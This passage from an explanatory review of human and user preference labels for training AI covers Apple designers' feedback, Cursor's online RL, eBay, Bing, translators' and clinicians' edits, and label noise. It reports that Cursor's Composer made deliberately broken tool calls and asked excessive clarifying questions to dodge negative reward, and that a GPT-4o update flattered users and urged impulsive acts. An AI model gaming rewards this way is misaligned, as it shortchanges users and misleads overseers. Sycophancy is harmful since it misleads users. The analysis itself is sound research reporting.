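The designers didn't judge one another's work, so these figures don't directly measure how much designers agree with each other. Only the ranking figure compares two people's choices between the same screens. The commenting figure means researchers preferred Qwen's rewrite in 57.3% of cases and the original in 42.7%.

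The overall rate was 61.7%, close to the simple average of the four tasks' rates, so each task probably received about 174 ratings. With that many ratings, each task's rate has a margin of error of 6 or 7 points. Revising is clearly ahead of the rest, but the gap between commenting and sketching could be due to chance. Researchers and designers agreed on the rankings about as often as they would by chance, while OpenAI's labelers and researchers agreed about 65% of the time even on the hardest pairs of summaries.

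### What a click leaves out

Wu and colleagues argue that ranking wastes what designers know, because it often makes them choose between two screens with different faults. In their example, the total cost is hard to find on a checkout screen. One designer might give the total a stronger color, and another might move it to an emptier part of the screen. Both revisions are better than the original, so a reward model can learn from both.

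If the same designers have to rank that screen against one that shows the total clearly but squeezes the address form into a corner, one might pick the second screen because of the total and the other might reject it because of the form. The training data would then contain two contradictory labels, although the designers agree about both faults and differ only on which is worse. Neither label would record that the total or the form was the reason. Ranking also limits designers to screens the model has already produced, whereas they can revise a screen to introduce a design that the model would rarely or never produce.

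This argument works best for faults that designers agree on. Peng, Bigham and Wu (2026), in *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces*, had 20 people rank the same 600 pairs of generated phone screens, then asked them to explain their choices on the 106 pairs that split them most evenly. The 13 who took part in this second step often considered the same features but wanted opposite things. Some liked light themes and others dark ones, and some wanted a simple screen while others wanted a complete one.

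Revisions can hide conflicts between designers. If one designer darkens every light screen and another lightens every dark one, their labels never contradict each other on the same pair, but they still train the reward model toward opposite color preferences. Researchers who check each revision only against its own original won't see the conflict.

### Were the revised pairs easier to judge?

The researchers may have agreed more with the revisions because revising was a better form of feedback, or because it produced pairs that were easier to judge. The study can't separate these explanations, since each form of feedback came with its own pairs. The two screens in a ranking task had passed the same quality filter, while a designer who revised a screen had several minutes to make it visibly different.

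Ranking also involves two uncertain choices, the designer's and the researcher's, while revising involves only one. If anyone comparing an original with its revision had a 76.1% chance of preferring the revision, researchers would match the label 76.1% of the time, because the revision is always labeled as better. If a designer had to rank the same two screens, the designer and the researcher would agree on 0.761² + 0.239², or about 64%, of the pairs. So 12 points of the 27-point gap in agreement between revising and ranking could come from fixing the label in advance. This helps training if the revisions really are better, but it doesn't mean that designers judge better when they revise.

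In the data from Peng and colleagues, agreement differed by 15 points or more between some types of screen, even though everyone used the same form of feedback. On average, two participants agreed on 62.4% of pairs (alpha 0.25). Agreement was 72% on screens with forms to fill in, but only 54% to 57% on login, camera and media player screens and pages of legal terms. Participants could also say that one screen was "much better", and these strong preferences matched the majority 77.7% of the time, compared with 66.9% for weak ones. Types of screen with more strong preferences also had more agreement (correlation 0.77).

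Time is another difference. The Apple designers ranked about 51 pairs each, at 12 seconds a pair. *FARPLS*, a study of an interface for comparing robot movements, reports that raters may overlook features that don't stand out and may label less well as they tire from judging many pairs. Its interface highlights unusual features and reorders the pairs to address these problems. Designers given three and a half minutes for each ranking might have noticed more.

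A fairer test would have other designers rank the original and revised screens without knowing which was which. If they agreed with the researchers much more often than 49% of the time, difficult pairs were at least partly to blame for the low agreement in the earlier ranking task. If agreement stayed near 49%, the ranking format would be the more likely cause. The test should also start from files without conversion errors. If converting a web page to an editable file misplaces some text, a designer who moves it back appears to have improved the design.

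Comments and sketches need a different control, in which Qwen improves the page without seeing any designer feedback. If researchers preferred those rewrites to the originals 57% of the time too, the comments would have added nothing the model couldn't supply by itself.

### What the code model learned

Wu and colleagues trained a separate reward model on the pairs from each task. Each one started as a copy of UIClip that had not learned from human preferences, and gave a score to a screenshot and its description. Training lowered this loss:

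loss = max(0, s(rejected) − s(chosen) + 0.01), where s is the score.

The loss reaches zero once the chosen screen scores 0.01 higher than the other, whereas the Bradley–Terry loss keeps pushing the two scores apart. The designers had seen only filtered screens, so the researchers added pairs from the full set to teach the reward model what bad screens look like. They used UIClip's own scores to pick the winner of each added pair, and these pairs made up about half of the training data.

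Every reward model trained for 100 steps of 32 pairs. About 1,600 of these 3,200 pairs came from the designers, whichever task was used to collect them. On average, each revision was used 25 times and each ranking only 1.5 times, so a larger dataset made the training pairs more varied but didn't add any training.

Next, the code model generated about 400,000 new pages, 32 for each description, and the reward model scored them. The highest-scoring page for each description became the chosen answer, and a random page from the same set became the rejected one. An algorithm called ORPO then trained the code model on these pairs. Because the code model never trained on the designers' revised screens, the revisions could teach it which of its own pages to prefer, but not how to write a page unlike any of them. This weakens one of the main arguments for collecting revisions.

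The six researchers also judged the results in 405 blind comparisons between six versions of Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, using descriptions that had not appeared in training. The table multiplies the agreement rates by the number of pairs to estimate how many more labels matched the researchers' taste than went against it.

| Labels for the reward model | Designers' pairs | Matching minus opposing labels (estimate) | Result |
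|---|---|---|---|
| None (original code model) | 0 | – | Baseline |
| UIClip alone | 0 | – | Better than the original |
| Ranking | 1,063 | −17 | Worst of the six |
| Commenting | 152 | 22 | No improvement |
| Sketching | 181 | 49 | Best of the six |
| Revising | 64 | 33 | Better than the original |

The paper plots the win rates in charts, and its text gives only the ranking. Each pair of versions was compared about 27 times, so one version would have to win at least 20 of those comparisons for the difference to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The combined ratings are somewhat more precise because they use every comparison, but small differences in the ranking are weak evidence that one version is better.

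Wu and colleagues suggest that sketching beat revising because it produced almost three times as many pairs, which outweighed their lower quality. The estimates in the table fit this explanation. Another possible explanation is that the sketching pairs showed pages displayed in a browser, like those the reward model later had to score, while the revision pairs were pictures exported from a design program.

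Agreement and model quality are also less independent than they look, because the same six people measured both. A reward model trained on labels that match their taste should favor pages they like. If the rankings reflected a different taste, the ranking-trained model could have improved by the designers' standards and still lost the comparison. Other designers, or people who use such apps, would have been better judges.

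### The comparison with GPT-5

In a second round, the sketch-trained reward model also improved two other code models, Qwen2.5-Coder 3B and the newer Qwen3-Coder. The improved Qwen3-Coder ranked first, ahead of OpenAI's much larger GPT-5. Wu and colleagues take this as evidence that a small amount of expert feedback can let a smaller model outperform a larger one.

The win over GPT-5 could come partly from a decent scoring program and from training on the best of 32 attempts, not only from the 181 sketches. UIClip had improved the older model in the first round without any feedback from designers, and the second round didn't include a Qwen3-Coder trained with UIClip alone or one trained on rankings. The base model also mattered, since Qwen3-Coder without any of this training beat the older model with it. The judges saw only still images of each page, so they could assess how an interface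 looked but not whether it worked.

### The same clicks, kept apart

The poor results of ranking may also have come from pooling the designers' choices. *DesignPref* (Peng, Bigham and Wu, 2025) found that models trained on about 360 labels from one person predicted that person's other choices better than models trained on 7,200 labels from all 20 participants. Random clicking would not have produced this advantage.

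This is probably the same dataset as the 600 pairs of phone screens, since the number of labels and the agreement figures are identical. But *DesignPref* describes the participants as professional designers with at least a year of experience, while the 2026 paper describes them as ranging from students who had taken an introductory course to people with design-related jobs. The data are therefore good evidence that people's tastes in screens differ, but weaker evidence of how much professionals disagree.

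In the follow-up on the most divided pairs, participants kept 92.7% of their original choices. They could see those choices, which probably discouraged changes, so this is a weaker check than asking them afresh. Peng and colleagues then built a system that learned a new user's taste from eight of that user's rankings and the choices of earlier participants. Twelve new users preferred its screens to those from a model given their written preferences.

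That is consistent with the Apple result, because a designer's comment on a particular screen is more specific than a general account of their taste. But it is a reason to check whether the 21 Apple designers each had consistent tastes that cancelled out in a single reward model. With about 51 rankings from each designer, Wu and colleagues could test how well some of a designer's choices predict the rest.

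### Familiar actions on somebody else's screen

The designers commented and revised much as they do at work, but the screens weren't from their own projects. A model had generated each screen from a short description, so the designers couldn't know who would use the product or what problems earlier versions had. They received a meal voucher for the hour and had no further use for the screens. They were domain experts using familiar methods, but they had little of the context and none of the stakes of an in-workflow expert.

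Wu and colleagues used generated screens to keep the conditions equal and because real designs are often confidential, but they acknowledge that such screens are usually worse than professional work. This may have favored revising, since a designer can quickly fix crowded text or a weak heading, while the problems left in a polished product may take days to understand. The study also had no group without design training. Anyone can draw a box around a price and ask for larger text, so it is unclear how much of the sketches' value came from professional knowledge.

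When the researchers asked designers what other feedback they relied on, the designers often mentioned usability tests and product usage data. A reward model that scores a single screenshot can't learn from either. It could give a high score to an attractive checkout page where customers keep pressing the wrong button. The edits professionals make in live work can reflect such problems if those professionals have seen customers run into them.

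## Feedback from people at work: code editors and chat ratings

Code editors with built-in AI can collect feedback from live work, without asking for ratings, by recording what programmers do with each suggestion. Cursor, which makes such an editor, trains two of its models on this feedback. Tab predicts the programmer's next change as they type, and Composer edits files and runs commands on request.

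### Accept, reject or show nothing

Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day, one each time a programmer types or moves the cursor. If it shows a suggestion, the programmer can accept it by pressing the Tab key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the reward with a simplified example. Suppose Cursor wants Tab to show a suggestion only when the programmer has at least a 25% chance of accepting it. An accepted suggestion then earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing the suggestion is

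0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

If a suggestion has a 40% chance of being accepted, the expected reward for showing it is 0.15, which is better than showing nothing, but at 10% the expected reward falls to −0.15 and showing nothing is better. The actual reward also depends on the suggestion's size and on whether Tab can jump to other places in the code.

This method doesn't require pairs of answers or a Bradley–Terry model, because the programmer's response sets the reward directly. But the feedback must be on the current version of the model, so Cursor keeps releasing new versions. Releasing each one and collecting the data for the next step takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

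Jackson and colleagues report that the resulting model makes 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor and has a 28% higher acceptance rate. If the 28% is a relative increase and the number of requests stayed the same, programmers accept about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01). Nearly all the improvement would then come from showing fewer unwanted suggestions. That helps people concentrate, but it doesn't show that the accepted code is better.

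### A new Composer every five hours

*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a similar cycle for Cursor's model Composer. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current version, turns the users' responses into rewards and updates the model. It then runs a set of tests on the new version and releases it if the results are good. The cycle takes about five hours.

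Cursor's A/B test of Composer 1.5 on live users suggests what the company wants to improve, though it does not publish its full reward formula. The measure of edits that persist in the user's code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response time fell by 10.3%. Cursor reported these figures itself, without giving the number of users or margins of error. Users may have complained less partly because they waited less.

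Cursor also disclosed two failures. Composer has to call tools to read files or run commands, and Cursor originally discarded training examples with invalid calls. Composer learned to make broken calls deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail, because these calls never earned a negative reward. Suppose, for illustration, that success earns 1, failure earns −1 and the chance of success is 30%. A real attempt then has an expected reward of −0.4, which a broken call avoids. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as negative examples.

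In the other case, part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so it could not lose reward for code it didn't write. It learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Such questions are useful when a request is ambiguous, but nothing in the reward stopped Composer from asking more and more of them. Cursor noticed the editing rate falling and changed the reward function.

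### Faults in the rule and faults in judgment

Both failures could have happened even if users had judged every edit correctly, because Composer learned to avoid being judged. Tab can also avoid a negative reward by making no suggestion, which Cursor intends because a programmer who is typing may not want one. But someone who has asked Composer to repair a program wants an edit.

Users' mistakes cause a different problem. Suppose a programmer asks for a function that calculates when an annual subscription expires, and Composer writes one that adds 1 to the year. The programmer tries it with today's date, sees the right answer and keeps the code. The function fails for anyone who subscribes on February 29, because the following year has no such date. The edit would still earn a reward for persisting. Somebody would have to test the function on a leap day to correct the label, because Cursor's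 data collection would have accurately recorded that the programmer kept the code.

Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are harder to cheat than a benchmark, and that a higher reward means a better model if the reward "truly captures what users want". Their two failures partly support the first claim, since Cursor caught the drop in editing before it went further. But monitoring is less likely to catch a mistake that users don't notice, because such a mistake doesn't lower measured satisfaction and may even raise it.

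### What an accepted suggestion means

Programmers also accept code they don't intend to keep. *Insights from the Usage of the Ansible Lightspeed Code Completion Service* (2024) examined a service that completes code for Ansible, a tool that automates computer management. Users initially accepted 65.9% of its suggestions. The rate fell to 49.1% when the researchers excluded suggestions that users then changed by half or more, which were about a quarter of those accepted. GitHub makes a similar distinction for its coding assistant, Copilot. In *The road to better completions*, the company reports a 12% higher acceptance rate for a new model and 20% more "accepted and retained characters".

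Even code that survives may have been wrong when the programmer accepted it. *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion* (2022) cites a survey about translating code between programming languages, in which developers tolerated erroneous suggestions and sometimes valued them. A flawed draft can save typing if its errors are easy to fix. In such cases, acceptance is a valid sign that the suggestion was useful, but not that it was correct.

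Acceptance also depends on the person. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026) found that accepted suggestions tended to come from developers who had accepted a larger share of past suggestions, and to follow longer gaps between suggestions. These patterns are useful for deciding whether Tab should interrupt someone, because that depends on whether the person is likely to accept. But they can mislead a company that wants to learn which code is better, since a mediocre suggestion shown to someone who accepts almost everything may be more likely to be accepted than a good one shown to a sceptic. Comparing suggestions that the same developer accepted and rejected would remove much of this effect.

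### Thumbs up for flattery

Companies that run chat products usually can't see what users do with an answer, so they ask for ratings. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how such ratings probably contributed to a failed update of GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model. OpenAI completed the update on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

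The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. In OpenAI's early assessment, this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI wrote that user feedback can favor agreeable answers and had "likely" amplified the problem. It did not report a test that isolated the effect of the thumbs ratings, so they probably contributed but have not been shown to be the only cause.

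A small change in weights can reverse which answer wins. In an invented example, the main signal scores an honest answer 0.2 points above a flattering one, while thumbs ratings score the flattering answer 0.6 points higher. If the two weights add up to 1, the flattering answer wins when thumbs ratings have more than a quarter of the weight. This shows why the fault lay partly with OpenAI's reward rule as well as with users' judgment, since the company did not have to reward agreement just because users liked it.

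Before release, OpenAI's standard tests looked generally good, and A/B tests suggested that the small number of users who tried the model liked it. Some expert testers said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. They did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the changed tone and style. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy. OpenAI launched the model because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

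The testers were experienced model designers who knew OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company's models should behave. In Coyne's terms, they were an extension of the company's judgment, and they noticed a problem that did not show up in the users' ratings. The A/B test was not an independent check on the thumbs ratings, because its measures of success included those ratings, along with side-by-side choices and usage patterns.

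OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and planned to give long-term satisfaction more weight. That should help when people come to regret following bad advice, though some may never connect the advice with what happened later. OpenAI also committed to blocking releases over concerns from hands-on testing, even when A/B results look good.

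### Estimating which users pay attention

ChatGPT sometimes shows two answers and asks the user to pick one. The choice is an ordinary preference label. OpenAI can't easily check these labels by repeating questions or inserting ones with known answers, because users write their own prompts. *Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025) proposes generating the two answers with a stronger and a weaker model. Attentive users should then pick the stronger model's answer more often than users who click at random.

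Their formula is

P(user picks the stronger model) = 1/2 + η(μ − 1/2).

Here μ is how often a fully attentive user would pick the stronger model, and η is the user's attentiveness, from 0 to 1. If μ is 0.74, a fully attentive user picks the stronger model in about 37 of 50 comparisons, a user with η = 0.5 in 31, and a random clicker (η = 0) in 25. The expectation–maximization algorithm alternates between inferring each user's attentiveness from these counts and estimating how attentiveness varies across users. The company can then train only on labels from users whose estimated attentiveness is above some cutoff.

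η can't be estimated from the counts unless μ is known. A user who picks the stronger model 60% of the time could be fully attentive with μ = 0.6, or only 20% attentive with μ = 1. Cai and Li therefore assume μ is known and the same for everyone, and suggest that engineers or language experts could estimate it from a few tens of comparisons. With 30 comparisons and a true μ of 0.74, the estimate's margin of error would be about 16 percentage points.

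The experiments used only simulated users, 400 in the main setup, with 50 comparisons each. Each user followed a reward model's choice with probability η and otherwise chose at random. The researchers then trained a language model with DPO, either on all the labels or on only those from the 80% of users with the highest estimated attentiveness. The table shows how often the trained model beat the original.

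| Models that wrote the answers | μ | All users | Filtered by estimated attentiveness | Filtered by true attentiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B and Qwen 0.5B | 0.98 | 58% | 64% | 67% |
| Qwen 7B and Llama 8B | 0.74 | 60% | 64% | 67% |
| Qwen 7B twice | 0.50 | 59% | 59% | 67% |

Filtering did not improve the win rate when the same model wrote both answers, because attentive and random users then pick each side equally often. In the main comparisons, which used two different models, it raised the win rate by 1 to 6 points.

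Like other estimates of reliability, the method can mistake an expert who disagrees for a careless rater. The experiments couldn't show how often this happens, because every simulated user either followed the reward model or guessed. Cai and Li's claim that users are the best experts on answers to their own prompts is truer of what users want than of facts they can't check.

### Stars, searches and crowd labels

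Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues (2018), in *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?*, compared eBay shoppers' ratings of machine-translated product titles with those of three bilingual annotators, whom the paper calls experts. Shoppers could give the English-to-Spanish translations one to five stars, and the annotators then rated 1,000 of the same titles. The correlation between the two groups' average ratings was −0.05, so one group's ratings didn't help predict the other's.

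The shoppers weren't necessarily wrong, since the annotators barely agreed with one another either (kappa 0.12). Shoppers gave one bean-seed title one star, while the annotators rated it 4.66. The translation left "Bean Bush" in English and moved "King" from the variety Purple King to the end of the title, after Top Crop. A gardener looking for Purple King would have had reason to complain. But shoppers may also have been rating the product, its photo or their experience with eBay, and the stars don't show which.

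Using the star ratings as rewards improved the translation model no more than using randomly shuffled ratings. Shoppers' search behavior was more useful. Shoppers typed a query in Spanish and clicked on a translated title, and the researchers rewarded the model for using words from the query. For example, someone searching for a bicycle lock typed "candado" and clicked on a title that used "cerradura", another Spanish word for lock, so the reward would favor "candado".

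Adding these word-level rewards to training on the same logged translations raised the share of matching words from 63.2% to 68.1%. BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation, rose only from 34.39 to 34.52. The original model had scored 28.38, so most of the BLEU gain came from training on more product titles, regardless of shoppers' feedback. The model mainly learned from the search data which words shoppers use, which is a narrower goal than good translation but a sensible one for a shop.

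Microsoft's search engine Bing provides the closest comparison between searchers' own judgments and those of outside raters. *Large language models can accurately predict searcher preferences* (2023) describes how Bing collects labels from employees, contractors and members of the public at or near the time they need the search results. Bing had about 2.5 million pairs of results, each with a better and a worse one. It treats the searcher's choice as correct and checks crowd workers, its own staff and language models against it. A language model predicted searchers' choices more accurately than any group of human raters, including staff.

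This supports the idea that outside raters miss something about what searchers want. It can't show whether searchers judge page quality correctly, because Bing treats their choices as the standard, even though distracting captions and unreliable pages can mislead them. The searchers also weren't necessarily professionals working in their own field. No published study appears to compare professionals' edits from live work with crowd labels on the same items.

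### Translators' corrections

Professionals' edits should contain more information than clicks. Translators often correct a machine's draft before publication. Berger, Exel and colleagues (2024) turned such corrections into preference labels in *Post-edits Are Preferences Too*, treating the corrected version as chosen and the draft as rejected, much like the designers' revisions at Apple. They used 7,000 German translations of Wikipedia text and 9,290 Russian translations from work on Microsoft Office. The Russian translations are closer to edits from live work.

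The translators left 6.4% of the German drafts and 56.7% of the Russian drafts unchanged. An unchanged draft provides no preference because the chosen and rejected versions are identical. It can still serve as an example to imitate if the translator left it alone because it was good, not because they lacked time to edit it.

Imitation trains a model on what the translator wrote, while a preference pair also shows it what the translator removed. Imitation followed by preference training gave the best results. On XCOMET-XL, an automatic quality measure that needs no reference translation, adding the preference stage raised the Russian score from 95.29 to 95.85 and the German score from 95.63 to 95.91. Berger and colleagues had used the same measure to decide when to stop training, which may have inflated these scores, but scores on a different automatic measure also improved. Berger and colleagues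 did not ask translators whether they preferred the new translations.

Deployment logs can also come from different people than those who will use the trained model, as *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) notes in a study of how to learn from edits in coding and writing assistants. For example, if a model is trained on edits by one company's translators, who follow a strict house style, another company may have to edit that style out of the model's translations.

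### When the doctor knows more than the model

A less obvious problem is that clinicians sometimes make edits that the model's input does not support. Many clinics use AI to draft a note from the recorded conversation between doctor and patient, and the doctor corrects it before signing. In *Actionable Feedback*, Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026) studied 30,000 such notes from more than 50 specialties and estimate that over 45% contained at least one unsupported edit.

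An expert's correct edit can still be bad training data if it uses information the model doesn't have. Suppose a laboratory result arrives after the visit and the doctor adds it to the note. The edit improves the note, but a model trained to reproduce the edited note from the conversation alone learns to add laboratory results it has never seen. Crowd raters, by contrast, often know too little about the task.

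The 45% figure is a rough estimate. A language model flagged 57% of the notes, and one researcher checked 20 encounters and judged 80% of them to be true cases. Multiplying the two rates gives 45.6%. The small sample alone leaves a range of roughly 33% to 52%, and the calculation omits any unsupported edits the model missed.

Clinicians' edits are not publicly available, so Jeong and colleagues simulated such edits to test their effect on training. Three small language models drafted summaries of hospital stays, and GPT-5.5 revised each draft to match the summary a clinician had written. The small models then learned to imitate the revised versions. Afterward, their summaries covered more of what clinicians had included but were less accurate when checked against the patients' records.

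| Model | Accuracy before training (1–5) | Accuracy after training on all edits |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 2.32 | 2.14 |
| Qwen | 3.39 | 1.94 |
| Llama | 2.92 | 1.95 |

When the researchers undid edits unsupported by the records before training, the models kept much of the improvement in coverage and lost little accuracy. Nurse practitioners then compared summaries for ten hospital stays. For eight of the stays, they judged the original model's summary better supported than the one from the model trained on all edits. The model trained on filtered edits matched or beat the original in nine.

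This experiment used imitation rather than preference labels, but a preference pair would contain the same unsupported result in its chosen answer. Filtering is also hard to automate. For one of the models, the program that classified the edits agreed with clinicians on whether the records supported an edit in 117 of 150 cases. It agreed with experts on whether an edit reflected personal taste in only 13 of 25 cases. Comparable work on lawyers' edits is hard to find, and Jeong and colleagues name law as a field for future datasets.

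### How much live feedback can tell a developer

The best argument for live feedback is that it comes from people doing their own work. *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion* cites a test of a tool that suggests function calls, in which the right call was among the top five suggestions 90% of the time offline but only 70% in real use. A programmer also knows the surrounding program and has a reason to reject code that will cause trouble. The programmer's decision to accept or reject a suggestion is therefore probably better evidence of whether it helps with the next step than a choice by someone who has seen only the snippet.

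The stakes improve the label only if the user sees the consequences before the company records the label. Jackson and colleagues say that Composer usually receives feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. An error message will often appear by then, but a bug that occurs only on February 29 may not appear for years, and a customer may be the one who encounters it. Jackson and colleagues expect longer tasks to bring less frequent but clearer feedback, because users will judge a finished result. Users will still be able to report only the faults they have found.

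Companies also can't assume that live feedback comes from experts. A hospital knows that a clinician signed the note, but a company can't tell from a keystroke or click alone whether the person using its code editor is a senior engineer, who is an in-workflow expert, or a student.

The mix of users can also change in response to the product. Suppose a code editor has 80 beginners who accept 40% of suggestions and 20 experts who accept 10%. If everyone sees the same number of suggestions, the overall acceptance rate is 34%. If half the experts get annoyed and turn the feature off, the rate rises to nearly 37%, although the suggestions are no better. The company has also lost feedback from half of the people most likely to notice a subtle mistake. It could find out what they would have objected to by asking experts to review a random sample of the suggestions that other users accepted.

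## What label errors do to the trained model

Live products can supply far more labels than any annotation project, but whether the extra labels make up for mistakes depends on the kind of mistake. If raters each pick the better of two answers 73% of the time and err independently, the majority of seven raters is right about 91% of the time. Their seven labels together are then roughly as reliable as one label from a rater who is right 90% of the time.

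If most raters like something about the worse answer, such as its confident tone, each might pick the better answer only 40% of the time. A majority vote of seven raters would then be right about 29% of the time, less often than a single rater. Wu and Aji's crowd workers came close to this rate when they compared short correct answers with long, badly wrong ones. Extra votes on such pairs make the data less accurate, even though it looks more certain.

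### Random flips

Most training comparisons have only one label, which leaves the averaging to the reward model. The simplest way to describe its task is flip noise. A rater forms a preference as the Bradley–Terry model assumes, but records the opposite choice with probability e, perhaps by clicking the wrong button. The share of labels that favor A is then

observed P(A preferred to B) = e + (1 − 2e) · sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)).

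The formula comes from older work on ranking items with crowd workers. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) states it in terms of q = 1 − e, the probability that a rater reports the choice the model predicts.

If e is below one half, the answer that would have won most comparisons without the flips still wins most of them. The ranking of all the answers by Borda count also stays the same if e is the same for every pair, because the flips then move every answer's Borda count towards one half by the same factor.

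Label errors shrink the gaps between scores, and they shrink large gaps the most. If e is 20%, a true three-point lead looks like a lead of 1.2 points, and a six-point lead looks like 1.4. A reward model that fits these labels would give a bad answer and a disastrous one nearly the same score. Smaller gaps also weaken the reward relative to the penalty for drifting from the original model, so the language model changes less in the next stage. A developer who knows e can correct the shrinkage by including the formula in the loss.

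Flips also increase the number of labels a developer needs. A flip rate of e multiplies the signal in each label by 1 − 2e but leaves the random variation about the same on close pairs, so the number of labels needed for a given precision grows as 1 / (1 − 2e)². A label that is right 90% of the time is therefore worth about three that are right 73% of the time (0.80² / 0.46² = 3.0). The earlier figure was seven because those raters all voted on one pair and had to get that pair right. When the labels cover different pairs, the reward model can learn the general pattern even if some labels are wrong.

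### Why three labelers gained only five points

Results from OpenAI's summarization project can test the assumption that labelers err independently. Stiennon and colleagues report that a single labeler matched the researchers' choice 72% of the time, and the majority of three labelers matched it 77% of the time. If the researchers were always right and the labelers erred independently, the majority should have matched 81% of the time.

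Three things could explain the shortfall. Labelers may share a bias. Some pairs may be so close that any choice between them is arbitrary, in which case extra votes add nothing. Or the researchers' own labels may be noisy, so that even a perfect majority would often disagree with them. The table compares hypothetical versions of each explanation with the project's results, including how often labelers agreed in the training data.

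| Assumption | One labeler matches researchers | Majority of three matches researchers | Labelers agree with one another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors, researchers always right | 72% | 81% | 60% |
| Shared bias: labelers are right 32% of the time on a fifth of the pairs and 82% on the rest | 72% | 78% | 68% |
| Uneven difficulty: labelers are right 94% of the time on half the pairs and guess on the rest | 72% | 74% | 69% |
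| Noisy yardstick: researchers are right 84% of the time and labelers 82% | 72% | 78% | 71% |
| Reported by Stiennon and colleagues | 72% | 77% | 72% |

Errors in the researchers' own labels explain the results best. The 84% accuracy assumed for those labels was not chosen to fit the results, but comes from the earlier estimate based on how often the researchers agreed with one another. That estimate is imprecise, though, and the reported figures come from different subsets of the data, so some bias and uneven difficulty could easily be present as well. Which explanation is right matters to a developer because, if the researchers' labels are at fault, extra votes help much more than they seem to. In the table's row for this explanation, the majority of three labelers is right 92% of the time, even though it matches the researchers only 78% of the time.

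### What happened when developers filtered labels

Stiennon and colleagues usually collected one label per comparison so that they could cover more comparisons. Labelers marked their confidence on a nine-point scale. Low-confidence labels improved the reward model less than high-confidence ones, but including them was still better than leaving them out. Dropping the labelers who agreed least with the others or the researchers "did not help" either. The paper gives no figures for these tests.

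The rule for flip noise may explain this. Suppose half the labels come from people who are right 80% of the time and half from people who are right 65% of the time. Dropping the less accurate half raises average accuracy but halves the number of labels, which leaves the reward model with about 11% less information. In this example, dropping people helps only if the less accurate half is right less than about 62% of the time. OpenAI had already screened its labelers and fired the worst performers, so probably few of the remaining labelers were that inaccurate.

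Other experiments from before 2025 found limits to filtering for agreement. Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, drew four training sets of 2,000 comparisons each from OpenAI's summarization data: one with high agreement among labelers, one with low agreement, one with a spread of agreement levels and one chosen at random. They trained a 13-billion-parameter reward model on each set and tested it on 1,267 other comparisons. The model trained on the spread of agreement levels was the most accurate, and the model trained on low-agreement comparisons was clearly the least accurate.

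Gooding and Mansoor also compared the reward models' scores with experts' ratings of news summaries. The table shows the rank correlations for the most accurate version of each reward model.

| Training set | Coherence | Factual consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| High agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Spread of agreement | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
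| Random | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 |

People agree most readily when one summary is much better than the other, so a model trained only on such pairs learns little about comparing summaries of similar quality. The model trained on pairs with a spread of agreement did best on coherence and relevance, but the one trained on high-agreement pairs did far better on factual consistency. A developer who picks a reward model by its overall accuracy could therefore choose one that is worse at detecting invented facts. The study varied the training pairs but drew all its raters from the same pool, so it doesn't show what would happen with more accurate raters.

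In *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) compared preference labels from crowd workers with labels generated by a program. They used the labels to train simulated bodies to stand, walk and run. The trained behavior could be about equally good even when the two sources often disagreed. Behavior was better with human labels early in training and with synthetic labels at the end. Training only on examples with high agreement between annotators made no meaningful difference.

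Human mistakes still made labels less useful in such experiments. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) describes agents that learned Atari games from 5,500 human comparisons. On most of the games, the human labels matched or did slightly worse than the same number of error-free synthetic labels, and they often worked about as well as 40% fewer synthetic labels. By the rule for flip noise, people would produce that 40% gap if they flipped about 11% of their labels. The paper also suggests other causes, such as contractors who disagreed with one another or who worked in bursts and so labeled too many similar clips.

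Errors can do much more damage in other settings. *B-Pref* (2021), a set of tests for learning from comparisons, found that existing methods often performed poorly when simulated teachers gave wrong labels. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025) reports that the performance of some methods fell by as much as 73% on particular datasets as the share of wrong labels rose from 0% to 20%, while its own method stayed stable. That method learns what the preferred examples have in common and rewards new behavior for resembling them, so it does not have to fit each comparison separately.

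These results are compatible with OpenAI's. Random errors average out only if there are enough labels for the difficulty of the task, and OpenAI had tens of thousands of comparisons of short texts. OpenAI also tested removing weak labels, while the simulations replaced correct labels with wrong ones.

### Giving some raters more weight

A developer can keep weak raters but give their votes less weight. If raters err independently and the developer knows how often each one is right, the best weight for a vote is the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p), where p is the rater's accuracy. A rater who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.2, and one who is right 73% of the time gets 1.0. The 90% rater can therefore outvote two 73% raters but not three. A rater who is right 40% of the time gets −0.4, so the developer should count that vote for the other answer.

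In practice, the developer has to estimate these accuracies from the labels. *Crowd-PrefRL* (2024) did this with raters who all answered the same questions. In most cases, agents trained on votes weighted by estimated accuracy did better than agents trained on majority votes or on any single rater's labels, especially when raters' error rates varied widely. If raters are about equally accurate, their weights are nearly equal and weighting helps little.

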